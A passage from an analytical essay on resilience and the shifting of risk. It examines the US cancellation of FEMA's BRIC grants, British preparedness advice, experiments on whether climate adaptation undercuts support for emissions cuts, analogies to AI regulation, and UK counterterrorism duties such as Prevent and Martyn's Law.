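### The American order and the cancelled grants

American disaster policy since 2025 is a better test than strategy documents, because money was at stake and a federal judge examined what the government did with it.

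On 18 March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14239*, which describes preparedness as best "owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels", with the federal government in support. The order made it national policy for states, local governments and individuals to play a "more active and significant role" against risks that include hurricanes, wildfires and cyber attacks. The National League of Cities' *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness EO Fact Sheet* (2025) interprets the order as placing primary responsibility for preparedness on those three levels.

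The order's wording fits Joseph's argument very well, but the order shifts very little by itself. Most of it requires federal officials to write or revise policies, such as a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a register of national risks within 240. It gives individuals no specific task, gives states no money, and creates no right enforceable in court. It does assign some blame, since the heading of its main section includes a pledge to end "the Subsidization of Mismanagement".

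The fight over money began seventeen days later. On 4 April, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced the end of Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, or BRIC, the country's largest competitive source of grants for reducing disaster damage in advance. BRIC grew out of a law from Trump's first term. Communities proposed projects such as flood defences, states put them forward, and FEMA chose among them. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) gives the sums, with commitments counted up to 29 March 2026:

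| Fiscal year | Offered | Requested | Selected for funding | Legally committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500m | $3.1bn | $487m | $251m |
| 2021 | $1bn | $3.5bn | $987m | $364m |
| 2022 | $2.3bn | $3.6bn | $2.2bn | $359m |
| 2023 | $1bn | $5.4bn | $991m | $39m |
| Total | $4.8bn | $15.7bn | $4.6bn | $1.0bn |

FEMA had therefore selected about $3.6 billion of work without committing the money for it. Under guidance it issued on 16 April, communities could finish fully funded projects already under construction, but those that had not broken ground would end. FEMA also said that $882 million from the 2021 infrastructure law would go back to the Treasury or to Congress for reassignment.

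The cancellation explains only part of the gap, because FEMA had always been slow. It had committed only half of the money for the projects it selected in BRIC's first year. By March 2025 it had reimbursed communities just $62 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post on an October report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). So the fair baseline is a programme that had paid out very little of the large sums it promised.

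Twenty states sued in July 2025. The official then running FEMA told the court that "FEMA has not ended the BRIC program, contrary to publicity otherwise", although FEMA's own press release had said that it was ending the programme. On 5 August the judge barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and on 11 December he ruled that the government had ended the programme unlawfully. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states went back to court. On 6 March 2026 the judge gave FEMA 21 days to invite applications again.

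FEMA did so on 25 March, offering $1 billion across two fiscal years. Applications closed on 23 July, and FEMA capped any single applicant at 15% of the total (FEMA, 2026). BRIC exists again, with $5.1 billion available according to the spring accounts, but it is not secure. The ruling doesn't compel FEMA to award any particular grant, and FEMA may still replace BRIC with a different programme.

### What moved in America

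Suppose a town had planned a $10 million flood wall, with $7.5 million of it from BRIC. If the grant is cancelled and the town raises the $7.5 million itself, the cost moves from federal to local taxpayers. If the town can't raise the money and builds nothing, any flood losses fall on the people who live by the river. If it builds only part of the wall, local taxpayers bear some of the cost and riverside residents bear some of the losses. Brey (2026), in *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, reports that communities have been scrambling to scale back long-planned projects. In Maryland, BRIC's cancellation put more than $80 million in doubt, including money for flood works in Crisfield and South Baltimore.

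The duty to act shifted much less. Towns and states already had to design these projects, apply for the money and build them. The court enforced FEMA's duty to run a grant programme, which is much narrower than a duty to protect people from flooding.

The duty was shifted openly, but the cost was not. The president said in public that he wanted states and individuals to do more, and voters can hold that against him. Congress had openly decided that federal taxpayers should help to pay, but FEMA reversed that decision by press release, without the legal authority to do so, and denied in court that it had reversed it. Congress is the proper place to argue that the federal government should pay less, and it can vote for that change. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning* mentions that a House committee passed a bill to reform FEMA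 in September 2025.

States also differ widely in their ability to take on new duties. GAO found that selected states' assessments of their own disaster capabilities varied widely, and officials described particular difficulties in rural and poorer places, even within well-resourced states. A uniform instruction to be more self-reliant will burden such places the most, relative to their resources.

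Federal money has become less dependable where it is still available. *More than 24 states sue Trump administration* (Casey, 2026) reports on a separate lawsuit over billions of dollars in disaster funding. The states say that to get the money, they must change their election systems and help with immigration enforcement, and that the conditions would let the administration end a grant at any time for any reason. A town that starts a five-year project on those terms bears the risk of losing the grant halfway through.

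### Britain asks households to prepare

The British government asks more of households than the American order does. Its 2022 Resilience Framework describes resilience as a "whole of society" endeavour, and its Prepare website, launched in 2024, advises people to keep bottled water, food that needs no cooking, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio. Households have no legal duty to follow this advice, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and NHS bodies to assess risks and plan for emergencies.

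The advice costs each household little and does not change who pays to repair a flooded house. Blame is the burden most likely to shift to households. After a three-day power cut, for example, a minister could point out that the government had told everyone to buy batteries.

Compared with the arrangement before 2024, when officials did not hand out torches either, the advice adds a small task for households and takes none away from anyone else. It would shift risk if councils cut their emergency planning because they expected residents to be ready, and such cuts would be visible in council budgets. Critics of British policy tend to look for less tangible effects. Dan Bulley, whom Finkenbusch quotes, argued that passing responsibility to local volunteers and "champions" makes people more manageable and has little to do with empowering them. He may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence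 would count against his claim.

Neither country fits the theory well. Britain gives households the advice that Joseph's argument would predict, but with no obvious transfer of cost. A large transfer of cost did happen in the United States, and it had almost nothing to do with telling individuals how to behave.

### Why governments neglect preparation

A government that cuts preparation might expect voters to punish it when the next storm arrives. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation at all. They combined county-level results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending in each county. Relief spending meant money after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops. Preparedness spending meant money beforehand, such as flood control.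 For county *c* in election *t*, they estimated, in slightly simplified form:

Vote(c,t) = β₁ Damage + β₂ Relief + β₃ Preparedness + β₄ Previous vote + county effect + year effect + error

*Vote* is the percentage of the vote won by the president's party. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as being on a hurricane-prone coast, and the year effect removes national influences, such as the state of the economy. With these removed, the equation measures whether a county's vote changed when its own disaster spending changed.

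Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief, such as grants to clear debris, only the payments to individuals won votes.

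Preparedness was nonetheless very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so spending an extra $6.7 million saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. When they included later years, allowing for interest and for flood walls wearing out, they estimated that each dollar saved about $15. This is an average over past projects. If the government built the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less, but it could save much less than $15 and still be worth spending. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

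Electoral incentives offer a simpler explanation for neglected preparation than a neoliberal project does, and they don't require a theory of the resilient subject. A president who cuts flood control saves money now and loses no votes for it, and if a flood comes he can win votes by sending cheques. This neglect may not be permanent. A later study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), found that people oppose such spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters.

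One trend in US disaster spending contradicts the critics' claim of responsibilisation. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government paid 11 cents in relief for every dollar of disaster damage. In the three years before the 2004 election, it paid 59 cents. Over the same period, preparedness spending per person fell from $1.41 to 53 cents, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism. In years that critics usually describe as neoliberal, the federal government followed a bad policy of covering more of the losses while doing less to prevent them.

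### Replies to the critics

David Chandler, a theorist of international relations, offers the most ambitious reply to the neoliberal reading, which assumes that a government could protect people and uses complexity as an excuse not to. Chandler takes the complexity seriously and argues that if nobody can predict or steer a complex society from the centre, the state isn't withholding protection it could provide, and it has to govern through communities and their local knowledge. For Chandler this makes resilience "post-liberal", a new way of thinking about government rather than the old free-market programme renamed. He isn't necessarily recommending it, and one of his worries is that it recasts economic failures as bad choices by consumers.

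McKeown and Glenn answer that if everyone is partly responsible for how things turn out, nobody powerful is to blame, which suits neoliberal governments. They also ask how to tell which local knowledge deserves support, since being local doesn't make it right.

Even if Chandler is right about knowledge, very little follows about who should pay, because a government can leave decisions to people who know the place and still bear the cost. People in Crisfield presumably know better than an official in Washington where the water comes in. Under BRIC, localities used such knowledge to propose projects, and federal taxpayers helped to pay for them.

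Other scholars object that critics assume a link between resilience and neoliberalism. Finkenbusch cites Ben Anderson and Delf Rothe, who think that researchers should investigate the link case by case. The *Introduction* to a 2019 journal issue on the politics of resilience accepts that the link is strong, but describes studies of how an anti-colonial artist and the alt-right have used the idea. Finance ministries and flood engineers can presumably use it for their own purposes too.

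The sociologists Nikolas Rose and Filippa Lentzos proposed in 2017 that critics stop attacking responsibility and resilience as such and argue instead about who should be responsible for what, how to hold them accountable, and what power and resources they need. They called demands for resilience without those resources "disingenuous at best, toxic at worst". King, Crossley and Smith (2021), in *Responsibility, resilience and symbolic power*, accept the proposal but think it puts too little responsibility on governments. Rose and Lentzos had praised what loving parents and resourceful communities can do. King and colleagues reply that love cannot heat a home, and that governments set the benefit levels and minimum wages that determine how much resilience a family needs. They want the people who assign responsibility to others to face the same scrutiny of their own.

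The BRIC lawsuit is a good example of what Rose and Lentzos had in mind. The states sued to restore a resilience programme, and they won because they could point to a statute and a sum of money.

Rejecting resilience altogether would also mean rejecting preparation that works. Aldrich, whom Finkenbusch also discusses, argues that communities with low incomes and little outside aid can recover well if people have dense social ties, and that intervention from above often has bad side effects. His argument concerns recovery, and Healy and Malhotra measured damage to property and crops, so neither shows directly that preparation saves lives. Bangladesh provides more direct evidence. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, while Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed a few thousand in 2007. Between the two storms, the country improved its forecasts, built shelters and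 organised tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. Much else changed in those decades, but the warnings and shelters very likely helped. The volunteers worked locally, and governments and aid agencies paid for much of what made their work effective.

### What policy documents can prove

Joseph relies on texts, which are good evidence for some of the burdens. They can show whom a government asks to act and sometimes whom it means to blame, and a change of wording between two strategies can reveal a change of intention. But they seldom record who ended up paying, what people did after reading the advice, or whose house flooded, and a single document rarely shows who managed the risk before.

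The American executive order gave individuals no particular new duties, though someone who read only the order would conclude that it had. BRIC was supposed to send federal money to communities, and its cancellation hurt them, though the word "resilient" in its title could suggest that it was one more way of pushing work onto them. The grant records are more informative than the order's text or BRIC's name. By GAO's count, FEMA awarded no BRIC grants between April 2025 and March 2026.

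## Climate adaptation and support for cutting emissions

Bernardi and colleagues borrowed their distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions is called mitigation, and adaptation includes building sea walls and planting crops that survive drought. For years, many environmentalists would hardly discuss adaptation because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Critics now worry that AI developers might similarly relax once society has good defences. The worry about climate adaptation is easier to check because psychologists and economists have tested it on thousands of people.

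### How adaptation became respectable

In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a kind of laziness. The worry was moral hazard, since a rich country protected by a sea wall may see less reason to close its coal plants. Adaptation also sounded defeatist to campaigners trying to persuade the public that it was still possible to prevent the worst.

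This position became harder to hold as the planet warmed. Even drastic emissions cuts would leave some further warming, and avoiding the subject of adaptation also harmed people. A farmer in Chad who has emitted almost nothing still loses his harvest in a drought, and a policy that deals only with power stations doesn't help him this year. At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed that adaptation must have the same priority as mitigation. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they set a global goal for adaptation and recognised that cutting emissions more now reduces the need to adapt later.

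On paper, then, governments accepted adaptation as a complement to cutting emissions, which remained a goal. The history doesn't show whether accepting adaptation led them to cut less, because global emissions rose both while adaptation was taboo and afterwards.

### What Joseph thinks donors are doing

In his 2016 article on international resilience programmes, Joseph makes a different complaint, that rich governments and international agencies use their past failures to justify asking less of themselves. In his account, they point to failed interventions, such as attempts to build working states after wars, and conclude that the world is too complex for grand plans. They then deny that they have the power or the duty to solve poorer countries' problems, offer instead to help those countries become resilient, and monitor their progress. This is responsibilisation between states, with donors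 in the government's role and poor countries in the citizen's.

Joseph found the reasoning in the agencies' own documents. The World Bank recommended flexible policies that would give acceptable results in many possible futures, and described firms as the "natural vehicles" for exploiting opportunities. In 2012 the European Commission defined resilience as the ability of "an individual, a household, a community, a country or a region" to withstand shocks, adapt and recover quickly, a list that does not include outside donors. USAID, the American aid agency closed in 2025, reasoned that since we can do little to prevent shocks, we must increase people's capacity to adapt.

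For climate shocks, that last argument depends a lot on who "we" are. An Ethiopian village can't do anything to stop a drought, but the United States, which has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, can't claim to be as powerless.

But these documents don't show that donors did less than before. Joseph accepts that the World Bank still wants governments to provide strong institutions, and that international programmes still work mainly through states. He also accepts that resilience can look like a new name for existing practices, though he says agencies were scaling those practices back. Establishing whether risk shifted would require evidence of who paid, and of whether talk of adaptation changed anyone's views on cutting emissions.

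### Does talk of coping weaken support for prevention?

Discussing adaptation could plausibly either weaken or strengthen support for cutting emissions. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) notes the concern that discussing adaptation could make climate change look manageable, but also the possibility that hearing what adaptation costs would make people more sensitive to the problem.

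Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one of two groups of people about ways to adapt to local sea-level rise. That group was more willing to reduce its personal emissions, and may also have been more supportive of mitigation in general. This held regardless of how strongly people believed in climate change.

The questions about adaptation also reminded people that the sea was rising, which makes the result hard to interpret. Victoria University of Wellington's *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012), a survey of New Zealand residents for which Milfont was the contact, found that people who received information about sea-level rise were generally more concerned and more supportive of action than those who received none, although the effects were usually small. Evans and colleagues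 may therefore have measured the effect of thinking about sea-level rise more than that of thinking about adaptation.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, avoided this problem by giving all participants a news article about the same irrigation technology. One version presented it as more efficient, another as a way to reduce emissions, and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority, and were keener to subsidise the technology, than moderates who read the other versions. The effect did not recur in a second experiment, about reducing the demand for air conditioning in public buildings, so it may well have been due to chance. Neither experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

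Researchers in Britain ran a similar test on 800 people in 2014. Each person read a text about either mitigation or adaptation, by either individuals or the government, and then answered questions about their beliefs, intentions and policy preferences. On average, the choice of text made no difference to any of six measures, including one designed to detect moral hazard. People who began with little concern about climate change responded better to the texts about adaptation, and people who were already concerned responded better to those about mitigation, but both effects were weak.

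In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) surveyed two European samples, of 616 and 309 people, and found that people willing to prepare for climate change were also willing to cut emissions. This doesn't show that one attitude causes the other, because anyone who thinks climate change is dangerous has a reason to support both.

Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet or removing carbon dioxide from the air. In a Facebook experiment on about 340,000 people, messages about geoengineering mostly made no difference to support for a large American environmental charity, unless the messenger or the wording was extreme. This should be a harder test than adaptation, because geoengineering gives people a much better excuse to keep burning coal than measures such as sea walls do.

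The main dissent comes from Germany, where Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) ran an information experiment. They argue that campaigns stressing damage close to home may push the public towards adaptation and away from cutting emissions. If they are right, making damage feel close, which seemed to help in the sea-level study, can also backfire. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports that political party matters as well as wording in the United States.

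### A cheap alternative to a carbon tax

The best evidence for the environmentalists' old fear comes from experiments that were not about adaptation. In American research published in 2019, participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some were also offered a nudge, a mild measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. These participants could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

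In the first five rows of the table, the nudge was either available or not. In the last three, everybody decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which policy came first.

| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same wording | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, tax described as more costly | 46% | 38% |
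| 402 people, tax described as more costly | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, nudge about pensions instead of energy | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people, order varied | 70% | 60% |

Across the environmental experiments, the nudge modestly lowered support for the tax, by 0.3 standard deviations. Three of the differences (72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 70% to 60%) were not statistically significant at the 5% level. But support fell whenever the nudge concerned energy and didn't fall when it concerned pensions, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The nudge affected the policy graduates as much as everyone else, although more than half of them had held jobs with some influence on public policy.

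Participants thought the nudge was much less painful than the tax and about as effective, though the tax would cut emissions far more. Some of them seem to have taken the nudge as a reason to avoid the more painful tax. In the last experiment, the researchers told one further group that the nudge would achieve little, and 72% of that group supported the tax. They told another group that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported the tax. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. A government can therefore probably promote a small measure without losing support for a larger one, if it is honest about how little the small measure will achieve.

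*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) later extended the finding from policy choices to judgements of responsibility. It reports two experiments on 1,800 people, covering climate change, retirement saving and public health. People who had learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem than people who had learned about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

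The effect doesn't always appear. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) had 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rate either mostly individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, or mostly systemic ones, such as regulations. In a stricter version, about 620 members of the Australian public each saw only one kind of measure or took a science quiz. In all three samples, seeing individual measures had no significant effect on support for systemic policies or on views of the government's responsibility.

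These null results deserve more weight when the groups are larger. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with about 100 people per group, like the first two, would miss it more than four times in ten. The later experiment, with about 208 people per group, would miss it only about one time in seven, so it is fairly good evidence that the American effect did not occur in Australia, at least with that design. However, among the same Australians, those who reported encountering more individual measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. This is a correlation and could easily have other explanations.

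### Why the results differ

Ghasemi and colleagues suggest two reasons. Hagmann and colleagues asked participants to propose their own policies, which may have led participants to repeat the kind they had just read about. Australians and Iranians may also be less inclined than Americans to think one policy must come at the expense of another.

I suspect the options people were given matter more. In the carbon-tax experiments, participants were shown a specific, unpleasant tax alongside a painless alternative. Ghasemi and colleagues' participants rated some measures and then said how much they supported a range of policies, including popular ones like investment in public transport, but they weren't offered a way to avoid an unpleasant policy.

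The adaptation experiments also tested a different substitution. Signing households up for renewable electricity is itself a way of cutting emissions, so the carbon-tax research compared two kinds of prevention. Evans and Carrico compared prevention with coping. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein supply the distinction that separates the two questions. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), they contrast policies that try to change individuals' behaviour with policies that change the system in which individuals act. Either sort can be preventive, and either sort can help people to cope:

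| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention by individuals | Fly less | Choose a chatbot from a more careful developer |
| Prevention through the system | Tax carbon | Require safety tests before release |
| Coping by individuals | Buy sandbags | Learn to recognise a cloned voice |
| Coping through the system | Build a sea wall | Make banks ring back before large transfers |

Critics of resilience often don't distinguish between the entries in the bottom half of this table. The climate experiments give little reason to fear that a sea wall will reduce support for a carbon tax. They give more reason to worry about focusing on individuals, which in some American studies shifted blame as well as support. If that carries over to AI, a campaign teaching the public to spot deepfakes is more likely than a duty on banks to distract from regulation. The line between the two frames isn't always clear,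 however. The renewable-electricity nudge steers individuals, but it works because the government makes power companies change their default.

Chater and Loewenstein ask behavioural scientists to consider how their work on individuals affects the prospects of larger reforms. They also ask who benefits when problems are framed as matters of individual behaviour. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from their later book, opens with a famous 1971 American advertisement against littering. Drinks and packaging companies helped to fund the group behind it, and some of the same companies opposed laws that would have made them take back their bottles. The oil company BP later did something similar by popularising the personal carbon footprint. Companies can pay for people to hear about the solution that costs them least, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter decides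 which solution people hear about.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms, but their finding is about two kinds of risk, and the question here is about remedies. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by telling some people about better fraud checks at banks, telling others about lessons in spotting fake voices, and telling a third group nothing, then asking everybody whether the law should require developers to test their models before release.

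Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only public opinion. Most of the climate studies asked isolated individuals about hypothetical choices, whereas governments and companies watch one another and bargain. No randomised experiment has tested whether adaptation leads countries to cut emissions less.

### Who pays for adaptation

Climate policy at least has a clear baseline for the cost of adaptation. In the 1992 UN climate convention, developed countries promised to help particularly vulnerable developing countries meet the costs of adapting. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received $26 billion in public finance from abroad, or 7% to 8% of that estimate, although this compares past funding with future needs and leaves out private investment and the countries'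 own spending. Much of the money comes as loans, which the recipients have to repay.

These figures only partly support Joseph. Funding rose from $22 billion in 2021 to $28 billion in 2022 before falling back, so donors did not simply spend less as they talked more about resilience. They haven't shifted the cost onto poor countries compared with what they used to pay, but they have still left those countries with most of it, despite the promise of 1992.

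Some losses remain however much countries cut emissions or adapt, as when the sea makes an island uninhabitable. Negotiators call these loss and damage. Klimafonds (2025), a report from Austria's public climate fund, says developing countries want liability with compensation, while industrialised countries prefer disaster management and insurance. Both approaches would get some money to a farmer after a flood, but only compensation would hold the emitter responsible. With insurance, the farmer or the farmer's government may end up paying the premium.

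Industrialised countries won most of this argument in 2015. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed to create a fund for such losses, but contributions are voluntary, and by late 2025 countries had pledged less than $1 billion. Hurricane Melissa did roughly $9 billion of physical damage in Jamaica alone in October 2025. The people who suffer these losses therefore bear almost all of them. Governments decided this fairly openly, though the countries likely to suffer most had little power to refuse.

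The International Court of Justice reopened the question of blame with an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The judges held that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, that this duty includes regulating private companies, and that a state that breaches it may owe full reparation. A claimant would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between its loss and the breach. The opinion isn't binding and doesn't itself make any state pay. But it weakens the excuse that many others contributed to the same harm, because the judges held that a victim can still invoke one state's responsibility in such cases.

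### Many emitters, few developers

The comparison with AI works best for things that nobody can take back. Past emissions keep warming the planet whatever governments do next, and people will keep using the open-weight models they have already downloaded. Some adaptation is therefore necessary under any upstream policy. In both cases, prevention also makes adaptation easier. Engineers can build a sea wall for half a metre of extra water much more easily than for two metres, just as a bank can deal with 100 clever frauds more easily than with 500.

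But billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating for most voters, which is why a painless nudge was so tempting. Compulsory testing would cost a few developers a good deal and the average voter very little. So I expect the public to have less reason to favour resilience over AI regulation than to favour a nudge over a carbon tax. Developers have a much stronger reason to favour resilience, and legislators hear from them. If there is moral hazard in AI, it is more likely to show up in safety policies and lobbying than in opinion polls.

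Because there are so few developers, it is also harder for any of them to claim they can do nothing, as Joseph accuses donors of doing. A country that closes its coal plants changes the world's temperature only slightly, but a developer that holds back the only model with some dangerous capability can keep that capability away from criminals for as long as its lead lasts, which may be months. This argument gets weaker as the technology spreads. If Bernardi and colleagues are right that ever more organisations will be able to train dangerous models, AI will become more like climate change, which has so many sources that stopping any one of them makes little difference.

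Harm is difficult to trace to its source in both climate change and AI. Scientists can estimate each country's share of past emissions, but they can't trace a flood to a particular power station. Only a few developers could have made the model behind a fraudulent email, but investigators can't tell from the email which model wrote it, and the harm also depends on the criminal who used the model. A court that applied the ICJ's reasoning could hold that a developer isn't excused just because others sell similar models, but it would still have to decide how much responsibility the criminal bears.

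The time available to adapt may matter more than any of this. Engineers can plan a sea wall using projections that run to 2100, while a hospital may get a few months' warning of a new hacking capability. When adaptation falls short, the governments of poor countries can cite a treaty in which rich countries promised to help pay for it. Developers have made no comparable promise to the people who have to defend themselves against AI.

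## Counterterrorism duties on schools, venues and the public

British counterterrorism law requires certain people to help protect the public, and will soon let a regulator fine some of them if they don't. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) describes the four parts of the national strategy, CONTEST. Pursue aims to stop attacks, Prevent aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, Protect strengthens defences, and Prepare limits the damage if an attack happens. Police and intelligence agencies carry out most of Pursue, while the other three parts also depend on teachers, doctors, council officers, venue managers and passers-by.

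Protect and Prepare are forms of resilience, but Prevent isn't. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes Prevent as stopping harm "upstream", yet Prevent gives schools and hospitals more work than any other part of the strategy does. A government can make other people responsible for prevention as easily as it can make them responsible for resilience.

### The duty to notice

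Prevent began in 2003, and the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 made it a legal duty for schools, universities, health services, councils, police and prisons. A teacher worried about a pupil should check the concern with the school's safeguarding lead and, if it remains, send a form to the police. Specialist officers then decide whether to refer the case to Channel, a panel chaired by the council, which can offer help such as mentoring or careers advice if the pupil's parents consent. A referral does not create a criminal record.

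Professionals and the public made a record 10,293 referrals to the UK's anti-terror scheme in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, up 39% on the year before (Rennolds, 2026, *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 36% of referrals, and 56% of all referrals involved no identified ideology (STV News, *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*). Channel panels took on 1,810 cases, fewer than one referral in five (ASIS International).

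The other four-fifths weren't necessarily mistakes, because by law teachers have to report a concern, not prove one. But any search for something very rare produces many false alarms. Suppose ten in a million pupils would go on to plan an attack, and teachers spot nine of them but wrongly suspect one in a thousand of the rest. They would refer nine future attackers and about 1,000 other children, so over 99% of referrals would concern someone harmless. Prevent is meant to identify a wider group than future attackers, so its real error rate may be much lower than in this example. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows what the people referred would otherwise have done.

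Missed cases are easier to identify. Professionals met their legal duty by referring Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times before he murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. An official review found that Prevent had closed his case too early.

Referrals often come back. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals involving children in the year to March 2025 closed without progressing through the programme. Nearly three in five referrals came from schools and colleges, and at least 65% of those, roughly 1,700 cases, ended with the child's case returning to an education setting, almost always without any support from Prevent. One school safeguarding officer told the commissioner that a pupil's second referral came back without an explanation. In such cases, the duty to act passes from the school to the police and back again. The school is no better equipped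 than before, but its concern is now on record, which could expose it to blame if the child later hurts someone.

### Teachers, doctors and trust

Critics have accused the government of making teachers spy on pupils and doctors spy on patients, according to The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’*. But when Joel Busher and colleagues interviewed and surveyed staff in English schools and colleges soon after the Prevent duty began, they found that most accepted it as an extension of their existing safeguarding work. Many still worried that it stigmatised Muslim pupils. Nottingham Trent University's *Prevent Duty, Safeguarding and Agency* also identifies discrimination against Muslims as a main concern among educators.

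In the latest figures, concerns about the extreme right made up about 20% of referrals and concerns about Islamist extremism 8%. But these figures leave out any pupils who keep quiet in class for fear of a referral.

The conflict is probably sharper for doctors, who need patients to speak freely. Doctors can normally share what a patient says without consent only for a strong reason, such as protecting others from serious harm, but under Prevent they are expected to make a judgement before anyone has committed an offence. ASIS International reports that about 36% of the people referred had at least one mental health condition or form of neurodiversity. If patients expect a psychiatrist to report odd opinions, some will say less, and the psychiatrist will find it harder to treat them and to notice danger. There is little good evidence on how often this happens.

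The Department for Education also has doubts about the present arrangement. Kate Dixon, one of its directors, told the Southport inquiry that Prevent was "not working for education settings", according to a Schools Week report reproduced on the *Community* page of the campaign group Prevent Watch.

### More referrals, less money

Most councils get no special funding for Prevent. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-terrorism* (2025), the minister Dan Jarvis said that the duty applies "irrespective of funding", and that even when funding peaked in 2021, the Home Office funded just under a quarter of the main councils in England and Wales. It has since cut the money. Using the audit office's figures, Merrick (2026) reports in *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* that 45 councils shared £9.5 million in 2020–21, but only 27 will share £4.4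 million in 2026–27. Referrals have roughly doubled since 2020–21, though they were unusually low that year because of the pandemic.

The Home Office also underspent its Prevent budget by an average of £5.6 million a year over that period. Grants to councils fell by £5.1 million, so the average underspend would have covered the whole cut. The National Audit Office saw "little justification" for underspending on this scale, and asked the Home Office to learn more about how Prevent's costs fall on councils and other partners. The government therefore placed a duty on other organisations without a good idea of what it costs them.

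The auditors saw evidence that Channel helps the people who receive its support, but thought it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch overstated this finding when it announced that the auditors had found "no evidence that Prevent is effective".

### Run, hide, tell

The public's part is voluntary. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, British police released a film and a leaflet telling people caught in a gun or knife attack to run, to hide if they can't run, and to tell the police when it is safe. People worried about a friend or relative can call a police advice line.

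Julia Pearce and colleagues tested the advice on 3,003 people in Britain and Denmark. They randomly assigned people to watch the film, read the leaflet or get no information, then asked what they would do in an imagined attack. The advice encouraged safer responses and increased trust in the security services. Evans and Reid, who criticise resilience, fear that people who learn to live with danger will stop expecting protection from the state. The results are evidence against this, though the safer responses were only stated intentions. The advice also takes little effort to follow, and the police still do all the work they did before.

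### From the Manchester Arena to a law

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as the audience left a concert. One of them was Martyn Hett, whose mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for what became Martyn's Law. Venues had to meet legal standards on fire safety, but most could ignore official advice on terrorism. Murray and other bereaved relatives thought people's safety shouldn't depend on whether a manager took the advice seriously. A voluntary system also puts careful venues at a disadvantage, because they pay for security that their competitors can skip.

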